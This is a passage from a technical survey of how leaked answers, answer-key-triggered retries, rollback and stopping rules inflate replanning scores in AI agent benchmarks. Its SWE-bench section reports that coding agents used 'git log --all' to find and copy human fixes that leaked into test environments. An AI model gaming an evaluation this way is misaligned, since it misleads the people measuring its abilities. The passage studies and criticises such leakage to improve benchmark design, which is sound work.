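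The correct history accounts for only part of this gap. Over two thirds of the scored turns were text replies, where training helped most. On tool calls, the best model matched the reference exactly only 18% of the time. The free runs also required the exact reference call within two retries, so an agent could fail by making a valid alternative call. The study shows that an average over turns can hide poor tool use, but it does not separate the effect of the correct history from that of the strict matching.

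### Starting from a recorded point

Some tests supply a recorded past once and ask the model to continue from there. The 900 step-wise tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark* work in this way. The model receives the instructions $S$, the tools $\mathcal{T}$ and the first part of a recorded run, $\tau_{1:j}$, and predicts the next $k$ actions, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 3:

$$(S, \mathcal{T}, \tau_{1:j}) \to (a_{j+1}, \ldots, a_{j+k})$$

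When $k$ is 2 or 3, the model has to write the later actions without seeing the results of the earlier ones, and all 12 models tested did worse as $k$ grew. A judge model scores the answers against the recorded run but should also accept other workable actions, which avoids one weakness of exact matching.

The benchmark also has tasks in which the model plans everything from the request alone. GPT-5 answered 77% of the step-wise tasks and 75% of the full-plan tasks correctly, while GPT-4o answered 58% and 20%. Starting the test partway through therefore makes GPT-4o look much closer to GPT-5, with a gap of about 20 points instead of 55. The recorded past is not the only reason for this difference, because the step-wise tasks are also shorter.

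Another 300 tasks test the response to a broken tool. The researchers take a recorded run, replace the result of an important call with an error, add a substitute tool to the list and ask for the next action. As in call 5 of the eight-call flight solution, the history ends with the error and leaves the recovery to the model. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and GPT-4o in 42%. GPT-4o more often chose some other tool. These scores are good evidence about the first move after a failure, but they don't measure whether the agent would complete a recovery. A ready-made substitute is also easier to find than a workaround that uses two other tools.

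*Lost in Recovery* (2026) instead starts agents from a past that contains mistakes. It takes successful runs by computer-use agents, disturbs them partway through, and keeps the cases where a checker confirms that the agent is off track. The agent then has to get back to a state from which it can continue the task. This tests the agent's ability to recover, which a correct history does not, although the agent still starts from a point where recovery is known to be possible.

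### When the history is misleading

An agent that chooses the right action after a clean history may choose the wrong one after a flawed history. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When History Lies* with pairs of histories from airline and retail conversations, one original and one with a misleading passage added. The request, the tools and the correct next action were the same in both. In one example, an agent has to change a reservation, and the added passage is a failed call that used the argument name "paymentId" where the tool expects "payment_id". The failed call changed nothing, so the agent only has to avoid copying it.

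When the misleading passage was inserted, Qwen3-1.7B got wrong 32.1% of the decisions it had made correctly with the original history. The rate was 29.4% where the right action was a tool call and 40.5% where it was a text reply. Copying explains part of this. When the passage used a different format for an argument, the model adopted that format in 66% of cases. The passage also lowered larger models' scores. With calls and text replies weighted equally, Qwen3-8B fell from 84% to 69%, Qwen3-32B from 72% to 66%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by just over one percentage point.

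The 32.1% does not estimate how much teacher forcing inflates a score, because Wu and colleagues wrote the passages to mislead. An agent's own mistakes may be rarer or easier to recognise. They may also do more damage, since a real mistake can change the state of the task, which the inserted passages never did. But the experiment shows that accuracy measured after correct histories need not carry over to the histories an agent produces itself. In the flight task, an agent that used the wrong date format in its failed booking might use it again in the reservation.

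### ToolSandbox's objection

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, object to any scoring of agents on predefined dialogues. They argue that two earlier benchmarks, API-Bank and ToolTalk, "cannot assess the agent's performance based on its own policy", because someone else's choices determine which situations the agent meets. In one of their tasks, a user wants to send a text message from a phone but doesn't mention that its mobile service is off. The agent finds out when the message fails, and it has to turn the service on and try again. If the phone is also in low-battery mode, turning the service on fails too. A predefined dialogue would already have revealed these problems by the time the agent reached the later steps.

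ToolSandbox lets the agent make its own calls and talk to a simulated user in 1,032 scenarios. It checks for milestones, which are events that must happen at some point in the run, instead of comparing each call with a reference. The order of milestones matters only where one depends on another. For example, the agent must turn on cellular service before sending a message, but it can look up the contact before or after turning on the service. An agent can make a mistake, repair it and still get full marks.

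This freedom can introduce errors, because a language model plays the user. It made mistakes in about 8% of runs, such as inventing facts or failing to follow its instructions. Alkhouli and colleagues chose teacher forcing partly to avoid such errors, and Kher and colleagues made it their main test because it isolates the effect of the tool list. Both choices are reasonable for studying single decisions, but Lu and colleagues' objection is much stronger for replanning, since an agent's earlier choices largely determine what it has to recover from. Lu and colleagues' own solution needs some care because they give the simulated user part of the expected result to keep it from inventing facts, and it could pass that on to the agent.

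## Answers disclosed by the environment, retries and stopping rules

Even if a harness keeps the reference plan out of the prompt and fills the history with the model's own calls, it can still disclose the answer through what happens after a call. The tools may give useful replies only to calls in the reference plan. The harness may also compare the outcome with the scoring key and then trigger a retry, restore the environment to an earlier state, or end the run because the task is complete.

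All of this happens in experiments by Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*. They built SLATE, a benchmark of online-shop tasks with 1,000 simulated tools, and used it to compare ways of searching for a successful sequence of calls. Their set-up suits that purpose, but the scores would be misleading as a measure of how well an agent replans on its own.

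### Tools that answer only the expected call

SLATE's tools are simulated. A language model, Claude 3.7, wrote the tasks, the plans, the tools and an invented result for each call in each plan. A lookup table links every recorded combination of tool and arguments to its result. When an agent makes a call, the simulator searches the table for a match, allowing for differences in format such as how a date is written. It returns the stored result if it finds a match, and otherwise returns the tool's default reply, which is unrelated to the task.

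In one task, a seller wants a summer promotion for a water bottle. The first reference call looks up the bottle by its stock code and returns a product ID, which the next call uses to create the promotion. A lookup with any other stock code matches nothing in the table and returns a default value, and a call that creates a promotion with that value also matches nothing.

A real shop would also give a useless reply to a wrong stock code. The leak comes from valid calls that were not recorded. Suppose the library has another tool that finds products by name. It would return the same product ID in a real shop, but a simulator that knows only the recorded calls returns the default. The reply therefore depends on which of the two valid lookups the plan's author chose. This is leakage under the definition, because a deployed agent would see the same ID in both cases.

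This leak can raise or lower a score. An agent that can retry may work through the plausible tools until one gives a specific answer. If eight tools look plausible and only one is in the plan, a random first choice succeeds 12.5% of the time, but four different tries succeed half the time. An agent that gets only one try may make a sound choice that isn't in the plan and get no useful answer. The effect also depends on whether the agent can recognise a default reply. Wei and colleagues describe this reply as an uninformative response that signals a failed step, but in the water-bottle example it is a different value, which an agent could mistake for a real product ID.

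SLATE's matching seems to be looser than this description suggests. Wei and colleagues analysed 68 failed plans that their search method had repaired, and found that about half of the repairs used a different tool from the reference but got an equivalent output. The model in that analysis, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 67.8% of tasks but chose the reference tool at only 36.4% of the steps that needed a tool, so many departures from the plan evidently did no harm.

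Familiarity with the benchmark still makes a large difference. When Wei and colleagues gave agents a memory of earlier runs on 50 other SLATE tasks, the success rate of a Claude Sonnet 4 agent using ReAct, the ordinary one-step loop, rose from 29.3% to 86.3%. Only 253 of the 1,000 tools appear in SLATE's plans, so the agent may have learned from the memory which tools the plans tend to use, as well as how to handle such tasks.

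A simulator can avoid the problem by computing its replies from a stored state, such as a small database of products and orders. Any valid lookup then finds the same bottle, even if the plan's author used a different lookup.

### SLATE's fixed plans

SLATE also supplies the plan, which divides high-level steps into substeps that each need at most one tool call. The harness takes the agent through the substeps in order.

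The agent's prompt determines whether it can see later substeps. The paper's appendix includes the prompts that Wei and colleagues used to build the dataset, but not the agent's prompt. According to the pseudocode, the model receives the task, the current substep, the history and a list of candidate tools, but not the later substeps. SLATE therefore reveals its plan one item at a time, as Guo and colleagues did in their comparison of tool descriptions.

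In a new attempt, the agent can change only the calls that carry out the given substeps. It cannot add, drop or reorder the substeps, so SLATE does not test whether an agent can revise a plan. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SLATE does not directly test whether an agent can write a good plan from scratch.

A precisely worded substep can also come close to naming the tool, even when the agent sees no other part of the plan. On an adapted version of another benchmark, UltraTool, Wei and colleagues made 10.5% of the tool-using substeps vaguer, changing "Use file writing tool to create and write content", for example, to "Perform file operation". The success rate of their search method fell from 79.7% to 72.0%. ReAct's fell from 69% to 65%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

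### Retries triggered by the reference answer

The search method is called entropy-guided branching. At each substep, the harness samples ten calls from the model and executes one that uses the most popular tool. It also records how divided the model was, using the entropy of the votes:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the ten samples that chose tool $i$. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and grows as the votes spread over more tools.

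At the end of the plan, the harness compares the final result with the reference. If they differ, it goes back to the substep with the highest entropy, substitutes another tool that received votes there, and has the model redo everything after that substep. It repeats this with other tools and uncertain substeps until a result matches or the budget runs out. The main experiments used a budget of five.

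The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives the share of tool-using steps at which the agent chose the reference tool.

| Method | Use of further attempts | Tasks completed | Reference tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| LATS | explores a tree of possible calls | 36.5% | 63.4% |
| Reflexion | writes advice for itself after a failure, then starts again | 44.7% | 61.5% |
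| Entropy-guided branching | replaces an uncertain call and redoes the rest | 54.0% | 68.5% |

Only ReAct's score describes a single run. For the other three methods, Wei and colleagues state that the success rate is equivalent to pass@k, the probability of at least one success within $k$ attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, this would be

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

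With ReAct's 29.3% and five attempts, the formula gives 82%. The actual scores are much lower, probably because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. But the formula shows that a score can rise steeply even when the agent learns nothing between attempts.

Most of the gain in SLATE comes from the extra attempts. With a budget of one, which allows no branching, the new method completed 32% of tasks, hardly more than ReAct. With a budget of ten, it completed 60%. Reflexion beat ReAct by 15 points although it chose the reference tool less often. Wei and colleagues attribute the gains of Reflexion and LATS mainly to trying more paths, with "occasional successes by chance".

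The UltraTool experiment separates the effect of extra sampling from the effect of checking against the reference. Self-Consistency, which samples ten times and takes a majority vote without consulting the reference, completed 69.3% of tasks, against 69.0% for ReAct. Reflexion completed 77.3%, and the two versions of entropy-guided branching completed 79.7% and 82.0%. LATS rose from 71.3% to 82.0% as its search budget grew. In this experiment, more samples helped only the methods that could continue after a failure.

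The SLATE comparison lacks a baseline in which ReAct runs up to five times from the start and the harness stops at the first match. This baseline would show how much of the 54% comes from choosing a good place to branch and how much from having five attempts.

Pass@k is a sensible measure when users have a reliable way to check results. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for five versions of a program and keep one that passes. SLATE's reference answers exist only inside the benchmark, so a shop owner who asked for several attempts would need some other way to tell which attempts succeeded.

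Replanning within one run requires more of the agent than retrying under pass@k. Suppose the agent books a flight for the wrong day. Under pass@k, the harness detects the error and starts a new attempt with no flight booked. In a single run, the booking tool returns an ordinary confirmation, so the agent has to notice the wrong date itself, cancel the ticket, and perhaps pay a fee before booking again.

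The verdict on the first attempt reaches the model in different ways. With Reflexion, the model's input has to show that the attempt failed, because the model writes the advice in response to the failure. Entropy-guided branching doesn't require this. The harness puts a different call into the history because the original result was wrong, so every later input depends on the scoring key.

### Restoring an earlier state

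Branching also requires the harness to cut the history back to just before the chosen substep, so that the model continues as though the later calls had never happened. In SLATE, the simulator doesn't need to be restored, because it is a lookup table that calls do not change.

Most tools in the flight task change something. Suppose an agent pays for a seat and emails the colleague, and the harness then finds that the flight was the wrong one. If the harness restores the state before call 4, the model sees a price and a budget check but no purchase. A real traveller would have to cancel the ticket and email the colleague again. The restored run leaves out that work, which is often the hardest part of recovery.

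Restoring an earlier state can leak future information even if the model retains nothing from the abandoned attempt. The outcome of that attempt triggers the restoration, and the harness then steers the new attempt away from a call that was part of the failure. Resetting the environment between runs is harmless as long as the harness scores each run separately and carries nothing over.

Wei and colleagues reply that their method does not need exact replay, which is a property of their simulator. They argue that practical systems can often support limited backtracking through checkpoints, rollback mechanisms and idempotent tools, where repeating a call has no further effect. They also point out that tree-search methods such as LATS make the same assumption, and they leave stateful environments with unpredictable results to future work.

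The reply is right about some systems. An agent that edits files can save a copy and return to it, and many databases can roll back uncommitted changes. Idempotent tools let an agent safely repeat a call whose reply got lost, but they do not undo the call. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot take back an email that someone has read. Even where rollback is possible, a deployed system would have to decide when to use it, whereas in the experiments the reference answer determines when to roll back.

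Test designers can include rollback fairly by offering it as a tool. The agent can then choose to cancel a booking or restore a file, the environment applies any cost or limit that a real service would, and the history records the call and its result. This is compatible with forward-only execution, which forbids only the harness from undoing executed steps.

### Ending the run at the moment of success

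SLATE's search stops at the first attempt whose final result matches the reference and returns that attempt. If none matches, it returns the original one. A deployed system with five different results would have to pick one without the reference, and might pick a wrong one. The 54% therefore depends partly on the harness using the reference to choose an attempt for the agent.

The harness can also stop a run as soon as the agent succeeds, as in TRACER's free runs. Suppose an agent reaches the correct final state in 60% of runs, but would go on to spoil a tenth of those by sending a duplicate email. The agent scores 60% if the harness stops each run at success, but 54% if the agent has to decide when to stop.

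An extra turn can also hint to the agent that something is missing, as with TRACER. SLATE avoids this within an attempt because its fixed plan determines when the attempt ends. Without a fixed plan, the agent should announce that it is done, and the harness should then grade the result once. A call limit is still needed to stop endless runs, but it should not depend on whether the agent has succeeded.

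### Later commits in SWE-bench

In the cases so far, the harness acts on the reference answer. The environment can also contain the answer, and the agent may find it with an ordinary command. This happened in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem pairs a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The agent has to write its own change, which must pass tests that the agent cannot see.

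The agent works on a copy of the project from before the fix, but some of these copies included later commits. The command "git log" normally lists only the commits that led to the current version. By adding "--all", an agent could also list commits on other branches, find the human fix and copy it.

The problem became public in early September 2025. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025) reported that Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, had described "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. SWE-bench's maintainers called the fault a bug. Their code for removing the later history had missed some of it, and they issued repaired copies of the test environments. They said that only recent models had exploited the gap, and only in a small fraction of runs. However, the initial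 search for affected runs was quick, and there was no automatic method for checking older runs.

Two months later, SWE-bench (2025) published a broader check of how often submitted fixes contained the exact reference fix, ignoring comments. The average for submissions to SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, and the highest was 13%, excluding one submission with a wrongly uploaded file. These figures make wholesale copying unlikely, but they do not measure the effect of the later commits, because a short fix can match by chance and an agent can read a fix and then write it differently.

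*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) notes that later commits leaked first in SWE-bench and then in SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that the leak in SWE-Bench Pro raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the environment-building code for a multilingual version of SWE-bench removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Agents could find the fix using the pull request number in the task description. After a full cleanup, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found evidence that models copied human fixes verbatim from the project's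 history in SWE-bench Verified.

The simplest fix is to remove the whole commit history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harness that does this, leaving a single commit with the faulty code. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead bans web access and two commands for reading the history. Where it cannot disable the commands, it counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used them.

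Both approaches also remove information a programmer would have, such as old commits that can show when a fault appeared or how someone fixed a similar one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a run with the full history restored, in which an agent found a commit containing the change it needed and followed it almost line by line. The agent's final message referred to "the fix pattern used before". The paper treats this as leakage but also notes that a commit older than the fault may already contain the answer. Under the definition used here, reading such a commit is fair, because only commits made after the agent's starting point are future information.

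*FrogNano* (2026) gives practical signs for telling past commits from leaked ones. A commit belongs to the past if it appears in Git's plain log, without the option that shows all branches. It is a leak if it is later than the starting version, cites the same issue and touches the same files as the reference fix.

A cutoff date lets agents keep the history they may legitimately use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing all history after the original issue and blocking network access in Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark. *SWE-Time* (2026) depends on such a cutoff because its agents search old versions of a project for the change that introduced a fault. They can inspect and test every permitted version, but they cannot see which change the developers eventually blamed.

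### Feedback a real service would give

An evaluation can keep future information out and still give the agent feedback, as long as a deployed agent could have received the same message at the same moment. A replanning test needs feedback because the agent has to find out that something has gone wrong, and real services provide many such signals.

| What the agent learns | Where it comes from | Fair? |
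|---|---|---|
| the booking tool is gone | an HTTP error from the service | yes |
| the new code breaks an existing feature | a test the agent can run | yes |
| the flight is on the wrong day | a user who asked for another day | yes |
| the new code fails a hidden test | the grader | no |
| the final result is wrong | a comparison with the reference | no |
| something is still missing | a run that ends only at success | no |

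It is fair for an agent to use failures from visible tests, however often it does so. An agent that writes a fix, runs the project's own tests, sees a failure and changes the fix has replanned based on something it observed. If the harness runs the hidden tests between attempts and reports the result, the agent may take the same steps, but it has information that no programmer would have.

The detail of a message matters as well as its source. A booking error message that adds "reserve a seat instead" is fair only if the real service would include that advice.

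A tool that resembles a real service can also leak the answer. SLATE's plan for the water bottle includes a call that validates the promotion before activating it, and a real shop might well have such a tool. It would accept any promotion whose dates, discount and product met the shop's rules. If the simulated version accepts only the arguments in the reference plan, the agent can use it to check its own arguments against that plan during the run.

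## How much leakage can raise a replanning score

A leak raises a score when the agent would have failed without it and can use the leaked steps. It can also lower a score by misleading an agent that would have recovered on its own. A simple model with three probabilities, whose values are invented for illustration, shows how the two effects combine.

### A model with three probabilities

Take a set of tasks in which something fails partway, like the disrupted flight booking. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent recovers unaided. Let $c$ be the chance that copying the leaked steps works in a case where the agent would have failed, and $a$ the chance that the leak misleads the agent in a case where it would have recovered. The measured score is then

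$$S = r(1-a) + (1-r)c.$$

The first term counts the recoveries that still succeed with the leak, and the second counts the failures that the leak turns into successes. The table applies the formula to a weaker and a stronger agent.

| Condition | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no leak | 0.30 | 0.60 | 30 points |
| working detour leaked ($c=0.8$, $a=0$) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 6 points |
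| outdated plan leaked ($c=0$, $a=0.2$) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 24 points |

With the working detour, both scores rise and most of the difference between the agents disappears. The formula can be rewritten as $S = c + r(1-a-c)$, so each extra point of real ability adds only $1-a-c$ points to the score, which here is a fifth of a point. About two thirds of the weaker agent's 86% comes from copying.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With the leak, it takes about 216 tasks per agent to make the gap twice its standard error, while 20 are enough without it.

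The outdated plan corresponds to giving the agent the original six-call flight solution. Copying it never helps, because after the booking error the plan continues with the calendar entry and the email. The agent loses one in five of the recoveries it would have made, perhaps because it adds an unbooked flight to the calendar. In an extreme case, the simulated robots that Pchelintsev and colleagues gave a fixed plan moved on to the next step when one failed, and they completed none of the changed household tasks.

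Leaving the leak in place and correcting the score afterwards would require an evaluator to know $c$ far more precisely than anyone is likely to. If $a=0$, the formula gives $r = (S-c)/(1-c)$, and this estimate is very sensitive to $c$. For a score of 0.86, $r$ is 0.44 if $c$ is 0.75, 0.30 if $c$ is 0.80, and 0.07 if $c$ is 0.85.

$c$ depends on what leaks. It would be much higher for a complete detour than for a general warning that tools may fail, like the one Zhu and colleagues used. SLATE's retries have a similar effect to a positive $c$, since they let agents try again after failing.

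The effect of a leak also depends on the agent, so a leak can widen the gap between two agents as well as narrow it. Two agents that both recover in 40% of cases would score 0.70 and 0.94 if, in the remaining cases, one copied successfully half of the time and the other 90% of the time. *τ²-Bench* (2025) contains a real example, though without a disruption. In its telecom tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer repair a phone service, and both can use tools. On their own, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks and o4-mini around 50%. When the agent received the full sequence of tool calls, including those the customer had to make, both models improved, but o4-mini, which was already ahead, improved more.

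### Why more information can hurt

Extra information cannot lower the average success of an ideal decision-maker, because it can always ignore the information and decide as it would have done without it. If $s$ is the extra information and $d$ is a decision,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_d \Pr(\text{success}\mid d, s)\right] \ge \max_d \Pr(\text{success}\mid d).$$

The decision on the left can vary with $s$, so it can also be the same for every $s$, as it must be on the right.

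The guarantee applies only to the average. If a supplied plan is right 95% of the time, it may be best to follow it and accept some failures in the other 5%. So $a$ can be above zero even for an ideal decision-maker, but the losses $ra$ cannot exceed the gains $(1-r)c$. The argument also assumes the decision-maker knows how reliable the plan is, which is not the case if a harness presents an outdated plan as sound.

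Everything in a language model's prompt can affect its output, and a plan is usually written as instructions, which the model is trained to follow. In *τ²-Bench*, replacing the agent's policy document with a more detailed workflow slightly raised success when the agent had no plan. When the agent already had the exact sequence of calls, the same change lowered success for both models. *τ²-Bench* suggests that the two sets of directions may have confused the agent.

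*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied a generic plan in 21,120 runs by coding agents. The plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a fix and validate it. Because the plan is the same for every task, it leaks nothing. Removing it lowered the success of all four models on SWE-bench Verified, but each model fixed between 11 and 34 of the 497 issues only when it had no plan.

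Many of these cases were due to chance. After repeated runs, each model still had between four and 16 issues that it consistently solved only without the plan. In those cases, the plan led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing its fix to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix, which Liu and colleagues point out it may have reproduced from its training data. They also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan, although the worst results for one model, DeepSeek-R1, came largely from badly formatted tool calls.

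A plan can strongly influence an agent even when removing it changes little. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents plans that differed only in which of two useful records to inspect first. In retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna inspected record A first in 91% of cases when the plan put A first, 85% without a plan, and fewer than 1% when the plan put B first. The model was following the plan closely, but removing the A-first plan changed little because the model usually started with A anyway.

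The effect on success was much less clear. Across 1,080 full tasks, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, depending on the plan, the model and the type of task. For the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval included zero. An evaluator who removes a leaked plan and sees no change in the score therefore cannot conclude that the model was ignoring it, and the same model might follow an outdated plan just as closely.

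### Oracle hints in LUMINA

*LUMINA* (January 2026) tested how much agents improve when an oracle, a program with access to the right answer, does part of their work. Because most benchmarks do not record the best move for every situation an agent might reach, the researchers built three small games in which a program can calculate that move.

| Game | Task | Help that raised success most |
|---|---|---|
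| ListWorld | shorten a list to match a target by removing items from left to right | a shorter history |
| TreeWorld | find a value in a tree by opening one node at a time | a summary of the current state |
| GridWorld | cross a grid with holes without exceeding a cost limit | a hint about the next step |

The planning oracle describes a small subtask before each move, and the action that completes the subtask is always one of the best available. The state oracle describes the current situation, such as the agent's position on the grid. The history oracle deletes the record of past moves. It works only with the state oracle, because the agent would otherwise lose track of the game. This gives six combinations, including one with no oracles.

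Unlike a leaked reference plan, the planning hints contain no future information in the strict sense, because they depend only on the task and on what the agent has already done and seen. An ideal agent could work them out for itself. The hints also take account of the agent's mistakes, so after a wrong turn the next hint starts from the agent's new position. For a model that cannot work them out, they therefore resemble a leaked plan that stays up to date, and they should help more than a fixed plan would.

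The main experiments used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each move, with their longer "thinking" mode switched off. Success rates fell steeply as the games grew longer, and each kind of help raised success rates in most cases.

Larger models succeeded more often without help, so they had less room to improve (the factor $1-r$ in the formula). To compare models fairly, the researchers gave the larger ones longer games, so that all models succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% of the time in GridWorld. After this adjustment, planning hints helped models of all sizes by similar amounts, while state summaries helped the larger models more.

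Deleting the history helped the 4B and 8B models but harmed the 14B and 32B models. The state summary contained everything needed to choose the best move, so an ideal agent would have done equally well with or without the history. The smaller models evidently did better with less to read, while the larger ones seem to have got something useful from the history.

In ListWorld, planning hints made little difference, including with Gemma 3 models and GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the hints identify which item to remove but do not track its position, which the agent must also give and which changes after every removal. A wrong removal also makes the task impossible to complete, since the agent cannot put an item back. When a hint leaves the hardest part of the task to the agent, $c$ can be close to zero even though the hint is correct.

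Across the three games, step accuracy was higher than task success. In some settings, step accuracy was above 60% while task success was almost zero. If errors were independent and any single error caused the agent to fail, an agent with 60% step accuracy would complete about 0.6% of ten-move games.

The same arithmetic limits how much a leaked plan can help. Suppose an agent copies each leaked call correctly 95% of the time and a single mistake fails the task. In the flight example, the agent would get all four calls after the booking error right about 81% of the time, close to the $c$ of 0.8 in the illustration. If 20 calls remained, it would succeed about 36% of the time. A leak therefore inflates scores most when the recovery is short or the agent makes very few mistakes in carrying out a plan.

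### Plans without leakage

Adding a plan to a prompt can change a score even if the plan contains no future information. The text may remind the agent what to do or distract it. To isolate the effect of a leak, an evaluator needs to know how much a leak-free plan would have changed the score.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for agents that operate Android phones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of subgoals for each task from the user's instruction alone, without seeing the app, the screen or anything the agent did. The agent received this list at the start of its prompt. The list gives the agent outside help with planning but doesn't leak future information.

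Tran and colleagues tested five agents in ten categories of apps. In messaging, file management, maps, contacts and clock apps, the subgoal list raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%, a gain of 3.2 points before rounding (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.1). In the other five categories, it lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8% (confidence interval for the change −5.0 to −2.0). Calendar apps had the largest drop, 7.3 points. If a leaked subgoal list changed scores by three points in this benchmark, it would be hard to distinguish from a list that leaked nothing.

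The first group of apps also shows that $c$ and $a$ are hard to measure directly. Tran and colleagues compared 2,285 matched pairs of runs, one with the list and one without. In 265 pairs only the run with the list succeeded, and in 193 only the run without it did. If the list had caused all these differences, it would have turned about 19% of failures into successes and about 22% of successes into failures. But an agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time with the same prompt, so both figures are probably too high. Liu and colleagues repeated their runs, which ruled out more than 80% of the apparent cases of harm for two of their four models and about 40% for the other two.

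A correct plan is of limited use to an agent that cannot carry it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gave web agents human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans had about three subgoals each, such as opening a page or filtering the results. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the links it tried to open directly did not exist.

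These figures put an upper limit on $c$ for this kind of plan. If $a=0$, the score is at least $c$, so a GPT-5 nano agent given the correct subgoals could use them to complete at most 36.4% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. This limit applies to high-level plans, and a leak that named the exact buttons and links might help much more.

Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents write their own plans and revise them once after a failure. After revision, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agents' plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in plain English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. Yet the revised plans led to clearly higher success. By then the agents had explored the websites and knew more about what would work there. Scoring the revised plans by their similarity to a reference plan would have counted this improvement as a decline.

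A supplied plan can also change how an agent reaches a correct result. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether every call in a run was valid when the agent made it. A valid call uses an existing tool with correctly formatted arguments, refers only to results that exist, and meets any conditions for using the tool. The study compared agents without a plan, agents that followed a plan they had written, and agents whose plan a verifier had first checked. The table shows results on 200 tasks from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

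| Agent | GPT-5.4: all calls valid | GPT-5.4: task completed | Llama 4 Maverick: all calls valid | Llama 4 Maverick: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no plan | 69% | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| own plan, unchecked | 47% | 94% | 5% | 74% |
| own plan, checked | 94% | 94% | 88% | 79% |

The unchecked plan raised success for both models, although it also led to more invalid calls. With Llama 4 Maverick, 138 of the 148 successful runs included an invalid call before the right result. Agents without a plan almost never recovered from an invalid call. Among runs with an invalid call, GPT-5.4 recovered in none of the 61 without a plan and in 88% of the 106 with an unchecked plan.

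The unchecked plan caused many of the errors that the agent then repaired, and some were easy to repair. In one example, the agent tried to remove a contact without its identifier, then looked the identifier up after the call failed and tried again. The two recovery rates also come from different sets of failed runs. For these reasons, the rise in the recovery rate does not show that replanning improved much. These agents wrote their own plans, so the results involve no leakage. If the plans had come from the answer key, the same rise could easily have been mistaken for an improvement in the agent's own ability.

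The advantage of checking the plan did not consistently carry over to a set of airline and retail tasks with a simulated user. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans made in advance may go out of date on these tasks as the conversation and records change.

### Tasks that need little replanning

A test without leakage still reveals little about replanning if its tasks rarely require a change of plan. Otani and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, comparing agents that choose one call at a time with agents that plan the whole sequence and replan only when a call fails. The tasks were questions with definite answers in databases or Wikipedia articles, such as which of two companies has more employees.

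In most of the 20 comparisons, accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. On KQA Pro, a dataset of questions about a structured knowledge base, GPT-5 mini answered 90.1% correctly when it planned the whole sequence and 91.2% when it chose one call at a time. Planning the whole sequence also typically cut the model's input text by a half to two thirds.

There were exceptions in both directions. On questions that combined several Wikipedia searches, Qwen3-235B scored almost ten points higher when it chose one call at a time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points lower that way on two of the knowledge-base datasets, GrailQA and GraphQ. On those datasets, it repeated an identical call in 29% and 36% of tasks when it chose one call at a time, but in no more than 2% when it planned the whole sequence. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out the rest of the plan encourages a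 model to reconsider its approach instead of repeating the same call.

They also made the tools stricter, for example by requiring exact database terms instead of accepting close matches. More calls then failed, and the agents had to replan more often. Accuracy usually fell by less than five points with either method, but Gemini lost 18 to 19 points on two datasets when it chose one call at a time.

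These results make a good case for planning the whole sequence of calls on well-defined data tasks. They also show that an agent can do well on such tasks while looking at tool results only when a call fails. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the agent notices unexpected results and changes its plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to stable, well-defined tasks and expect that choosing one call at a time may still be better when an agent has to explore.

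A simple calculation shows how easily such tasks can hide differences in replanning. Suppose only one task in ten requires it, and two agents complete 90% of the others. If the agents recover in 30% and 60% of the tasks that do require replanning, their overall scores are

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 87\%.$$

One agent recovers twice as often as the other, but their overall scores differ by only three points. Reporting the disrupted tasks separately would show the full 30-point difference.

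### An experiment that would measure the effect

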